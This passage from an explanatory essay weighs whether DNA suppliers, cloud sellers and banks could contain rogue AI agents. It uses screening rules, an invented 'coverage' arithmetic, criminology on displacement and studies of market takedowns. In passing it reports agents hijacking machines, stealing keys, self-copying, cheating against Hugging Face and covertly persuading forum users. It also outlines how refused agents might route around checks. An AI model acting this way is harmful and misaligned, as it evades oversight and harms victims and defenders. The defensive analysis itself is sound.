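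An agent also can't download DNA or copy it from a hijacked computer. Somebody has to make it, deliver it to an address and handle it in a laboratory, and people at each step may notice something wrong. Production and delivery usually take days, which gives a reviewer time to ask questions. Because few customers order anything dangerous, careful checks delay few honest customers.

The gene synthesis market is also fairly concentrated. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has said that its members, who have agreed to screen both orders and customers, account for about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. The remaining 20 per cent is a more serious gap than a careless bank was with spam, because a single dangerous order could do more harm than thousands of sales of fake watches.

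Screening can also be careless. In a test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped orders that thorough screening should have stopped. Suppliers could do much better, since the orders contained the information they needed.

### Rules for DNA suppliers

A supplier that screens carefully pays for software and expert staff, and may lose impatient customers to a less careful rival. Screening rules that apply to every supplier would remove that disadvantage.

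The United States has relied mainly on voluntary guidance and on conditions attached to federal research funding. The health department first issued guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA in 2010 and revised it in 2023. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders. The requirement was due to take effect in spring 2025.

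In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In July the administration's AI Action Plan supported mandatory screening for federally funded institutions and proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers. But the deadline passed in August without a replacement, which left suppliers and laboratories unsure what they had to do.

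Such a requirement would still miss buyers who don't use federal money, including private companies and, presumably, anyone acting for a rogue agent. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make suppliers screen all customers. No federal law then imposed a general duty to screen.

The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would require companies that sell synthetic DNA in the European Union to check orders and customers. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on the text before it becomes law, and companies would then need time to comply. The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024.

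## Measuring how much gatekeeping covers

If every DNA supplier screened its orders properly, an agent that needed synthetic DNA would be in serious trouble, but one that worked through stolen accounts wouldn't notice. Coverage is a way of comparing such cases. It is the share of an agent's reach that disappears when commercial gatekeepers refuse to deal with it:

coverage = (reach before refusal − reach after refusal) ÷ reach before refusal

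If coverage is 100 per cent, the agent can do nothing without sellers, and if it is zero, their refusal has no effect on what the agent can do. Reach has no agreed unit, so the figures in the following example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of real coverage.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent has three routes to some harmful result. Buying computing power gives it a reach of 100, hijacking machines gives it 30, and persuading people to help gives it 20. Sellers can close only the first route.

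If the agent can use only its best route, refusal cuts its reach from 100 to 30, so coverage is 70 per cent. If it can use all three routes at once and their effects add up, refusal cuts its reach from 150 to 50, so coverage is 67 per cent.

Either figure sounds impressive, but whether refusal prevents any harm depends on how much reach the agent's aim requires.

| Reach the aim requires | If the agent can use only its best route | If the routes add up |
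|---|---|---|
| 25 | Refusal prevents nothing, as 30 remains | Refusal prevents nothing, as 50 remains |
| 40 | Refusal prevents the harm | Refusal prevents nothing, as 50 remains |
| 60 | Refusal prevents the harm | Refusal prevents the harm |
| 120 | The agent could never have done it | Refusal prevents the harm |

An agent that needs a reach of 25 to achieve its aim can lose 70 per cent of its reach and still achieve it. A claim that sellers would contain harmful agents therefore means little unless it is clear what the agents are trying to achieve.

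The share of routes that sellers can close is a poor measure of coverage. In the example, sellers can close only one route in three, yet coverage is about twice that share. Adding seven trivial routes, each with a reach of 1, would lower the share to one in ten, but coverage would still be 70 per cent if only the best route counts and 64 per cent if the routes add up. Counting routes can also overstate coverage, which is more dangerous. Sellers might be able to close nine routes out of ten and achieve nothing, because the tenth was already the agent's best route.

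Real figures for computing power show the same thing. Suppose a group of agents spent $200 million a year on computing, roughly as in METR's fraud scenario. The thieves who stole METR's key used AI at a rate of about $10.6 million a year. If the agents could no longer buy computing and had to rely on stolen keys at that rate, they would lose about 95 per cent of their computing power, even if they could replace each key as it stopped working. They could not train a frontier model with what remained, but they would have plenty for persuading people by text or breaking into other systems.

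### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if an agent can use one in place of the other, and complements if it needs both. Bought and hijacked computers are substitutes for many purposes, so an agent that loses one kind can use the other. A computer and a model to run on it are complements because neither is useful without the other.

Refusal works best on an input that every route needs and that has no substitute. If all three routes in the example needed something that only sellers supplied, refusal would reduce the agent's reach to zero. Coverage would then be 100 per cent, regardless of the number of routes.

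Most real cases are mixed. For example, an agent might need a computer to persuade anyone, but it could either buy or hijack one. The table uses the same invented figures to show how much reach the agent keeps.

| Who acts | Reach left, best route only | Reach left, routes added up |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 150 |
| Sellers refuse the agent | 30 | 50 |
| Owners secure their machines | 100 | 120 |
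| Both | 0 | 0 |

If the agent can use only its best route, securing machines achieves nothing by itself, because the agent keeps buying. But once sellers refuse, securing machines removes everything the agent has left. Someone who tested each defence separately would wrongly conclude that owners were wasting their time securing machines. Here too, the defences are complements, so a low figure for one is not a good reason to abandon it.

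### Whether blocked offenders go elsewhere

In the example so far, refusal leaves the other routes unchanged, but a refused agent might put more effort into hijacking. If that raised the reach of hijacked machines from 30 to 45, coverage on the best-route calculation would fall from 70 to 55 per cent.

Criminologists call it displacement when a measure causes crime to shift to another place or form, and diffusion of benefits when the measure also reduces crime it did not target. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. Across 574 observations, they found displacement in 26 per cent and diffusion of benefits in 27 per cent. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the amount of crime that moved to another place tended to be smaller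 than the amount prevented, so the measures still reduced crime overall.

*The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks these results down by type. The table's last column lists what each kind of move might mean for an agent that a seller had refused.

| What the offender changes | Observations | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits | Possible equivalent for an agent |
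|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% | Trying another cloud company |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% | Turning from fraud to extortion |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% | Picking a victim with weaker security |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% | Using a stolen account instead of opening one |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% | Waiting and trying again |

One of the guide's examples closely resembles a know-your-customer check. New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had moved on to a range of other crimes.

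These results are encouraging for anyone who wants banks to refuse AI agents. But the evidence is thinnest on the most important question, which is whether offenders change their methods, as an agent would by stealing instead of buying. Researchers looked for that change only 49 times. Offenders may also switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud, which a study would miss. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the evaluations had weak designs and that the percentages are only a general guide.

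A newer review, *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, covers studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 (55 per cent) found some, while 30 of the 33 that looked for diffusion of benefits found it. CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, but the comparison is shaky because fewer than half as many studies looked for diffusion, and researchers may have looked for it where they expected to find it. CREST's displacement figure is higher than Guerette and Bowers's, but they counted observations rather than studies, so the two reviews don't show that displacement has become more common.

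CREST describes how employees at the port of Rotterdam became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port improved its security. They helped smugglers past the checks or supplied information and access cards. An AI agent that couldn't open an account might similarly look for an employee who could give it access.

### What happens when police close online markets

Online offenders can move without travelling, so we might expect more displacement among them. In *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2020) used Bitcoin records to study 24 unexpected closures of websites that sold illegal goods. Police raids caused some of the closures, and in others the operators stole their customers' money. Total trade across all the markets recovered in nine days on average, and within three days in half the cases.

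Some users gave up, but they were mostly small customers. The median user who moved to another market had traded about $3,900 in total, ten times as much as the median user who didn't. On average, about two-thirds of those who moved chose the same new market, usually the largest remaining one.

Police had slightly more success against booters, which sell attacks on websites. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that more than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, but their new addresses attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent for six weeks at most. A second round of seizures five months later had little effect on attacks.

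Ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, seem less resilient. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues followed 17 groups that were still publishing victims' names when the authorities acted against them. The measures included arrests, sanctions and freezing the groups' cryptocurrency. Seven groups stopped, two reappeared under new names and eight carried on, usually with fewer victims than before. However, another study cited in the paper found that the average ransomware strain in 2022 lasted only 70 days, so some of the seven might have stopped anyway. Groups may also have changed their names without anyone finding out.

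### How far this applies to software agents

None of these studies involved AI agents, so the best guide to how agents would respond is why human offenders move elsewhere or stop. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, this depends mainly on how motivated they are, how familiar they are with other targets and methods, and whether another opportunity is close at hand. If a local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one. Even determined offenders need time to learn about new targets or methods, and they commit fewer crimes in the meantime.

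An agent would probably lose less time, because its model learned about a wide range of methods in training and agents can share what they discover, as those that attacked Hugging Face did on their message board. Distance hardly slows software, although a shortage of suitable hardware might.

Agents' motivation is harder to judge. The Hugging Face agents worked on their cheat for days, but one agent there declined to take part in the attack, and Qwen3.5-122B usually refused to copy itself. A developer can train a model to give up when someone says no, which isn't possible with a career criminal. But whoever runs an open-weight model can train it to keep trying.

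Diffusion of benefits depends partly on fear. Offenders hear that the police are active somewhere, don't know how far the risk extends, and avoid the surrounding area too. An agent does not face prison and may not have heard about the new checks. The person running it may fear prison and know about the checks, so the findings about people should apply fairly well to agents that people direct. For an agent acting on its own, a reasonable guess is that there would be more displacement and less diffusion.

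### Whether partial refusal is worth much

Supporters of gatekeeping can argue that even incomplete refusal can slow harmful agents down, expose them and limit their size. *How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support. In the experiment, 392 people played buyers and sellers in small online markets where sellers could cheat. In some markets, each purchase had a 20 per cent chance of never arriving, and buyers weren't told that the seller might not be to blame. Sellers in these markets earned 63 per cent less than those in undisturbed markets. The gains from trade were 70 per cent lower, partly because disappointed buyers stopped buying. Randomly changing 20 per cent of sellers' ratings had no such effect.

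A disruption that affected one sale in five caused far more than a fifth of the possible damage. The players couldn't move to another market, though, whereas dark-web traders did so within days.

Refusing to serve an agent can also expose it. An agent that can't open an account in its own name has to steal one or recruit a helper, and either step may lead to its detection. It is also still very hard for anyone to get thousands of connected chips without going through a seller.

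Critics can reply that sellers control the routes a capable agent would need least. That is right only if agents get better at taking things faster than they get better at using what they buy. In the invented example, if better hijacking raised that route's reach from 30 to 90 and nothing else changed, coverage would fall from 70 to 10 per cent without any seller becoming careless. But a more capable agent would also do more with the computers it bought. If the reach of both routes tripled, to 300 and 90, coverage would still be 70 per cent. Claude models' improvement at installing a model on a hijacked machine suggests rapid progress at taking, but nobody has a comparable figure for progress at using what agents buy.

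Partial refusal may also leave the strongest agents in place. In the experiment by Gallo and colleagues, the largest seller's market share was 59 per cent when deliveries were disrupted and 41 per cent when they were not. A seller with two sales in a round was unlikely to have both deliveries disrupted, so its reputation suffered less. Similarly, if banks turn away clumsy agents, those that are better at getting round the banks could face less competition.

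Supporters of gatekeeping have the better argument when an agent's aim requires a lot of money or hardware, but critics have the better one when the aim is a single break-in or a smear campaign, because the agent may never need anything from a seller.

### The case for many defences

Narayanan and Kapoor want to address misuse through resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) argues that keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat it. They would rather spread defences across society, so that a failure in one place does less damage.

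Their argument is about restrictions on who may have powerful models rather than refusal by sellers, but part of it applies here too. Thousands of banks and cloud companies can each refuse to serve an agent, but an agent that no longer needs to buy anything gets past all of them at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, because companies have to build products and change how they work. In the 2026 essay they acknowledge that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to do either.

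*AI as Normal Technology* sorts resilience measures into four groups. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds expertise in government and requires AI developers to be more open. The third includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI. According to the paper, these three should be useful whatever happens with AI. The fourth includes releasing open models and having several regulators instead of one, and the paper acknowledges that these measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Releasing open models could also help a much less capable AI, because a self-copying program needs an open-weight model.

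Some people who reject the view that AI is a normal technology still want stronger defences. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the policy conclusions drawn from that view may be correct precisely because AI isn't normal.

The main weakness of resilience is that somebody has to organise and pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. They blame slow government, particularly in the United States, where such a programme needs new laws, money and cooperation between agencies. Restricting a few AI companies is easier and puts the burden on the businesses that create the risk.

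### Defending the routes that sellers don't control

Repairing software flaws protects computers from hijacking. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody stopped the internet worms of earlier decades by restricting access to computers. Software makers instead paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically, built safer browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing repairs. The worms still did billions of dollars of damage, and the improvements took years. The PaperCut attack showed that the difficulty now is speed, because few schools have staff who can repair everything within four days of a warning.

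The contrast between Hugging Face's fairly quick response and METR's three-week theft suggests that monitoring protects against stolen credentials. Monitoring need not be equally thorough everywhere. The Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024) summarises 65 studies of police who concentrated on the places with the most crime. The police achieved small but meaningful reductions, and nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. Street crime is very different from computer intrusion, but the finding gives some support to starting monitoring with the clusters and accounts with the most computing power to steal.

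Moderators can make it harder for an agent to reach people through free services, but the evidence from booters is mixed. When Hack Forums, then the largest hacking forum, banned booters' advertisements in 2016, the sellers scattered across private chat channels. Vu and colleagues report better results from search engines. Britain's National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 removal requests between April and August 2024, and booters have now almost disappeared from search results. Booters need customers to find them, but an AI can post its argument on an ordinary forum, where people will read it without having looked for it. Moderators there have to spot the AI, and those on r/changemyview didn't in four months.

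The agency also tried persuasion. From December 2017 to June 2018, it bought advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for such attacks that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds and seems to have stopped attacks on British targets from growing for six months, while attacks elsewhere kept rising. The effect ended soon after the advertisements stopped. Such warnings can reach the people who run harmful agents, but probably not an agent acting alone.

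Checks inside organisations protect against persuasion and careless grants of authority. They include requiring a second person's approval, limiting what any one account can do and letting staff report problems safely. There is less evidence about these checks than about software repairs. In one success, the maintainer refused the rogue agent's code in July 2026, though a student's warning helped him. Better technical security makes staff with access more valuable to an intruder, as the Rotterdam employees illustrate, so an organisation that improves its security should expect more attempts to win over its staff.
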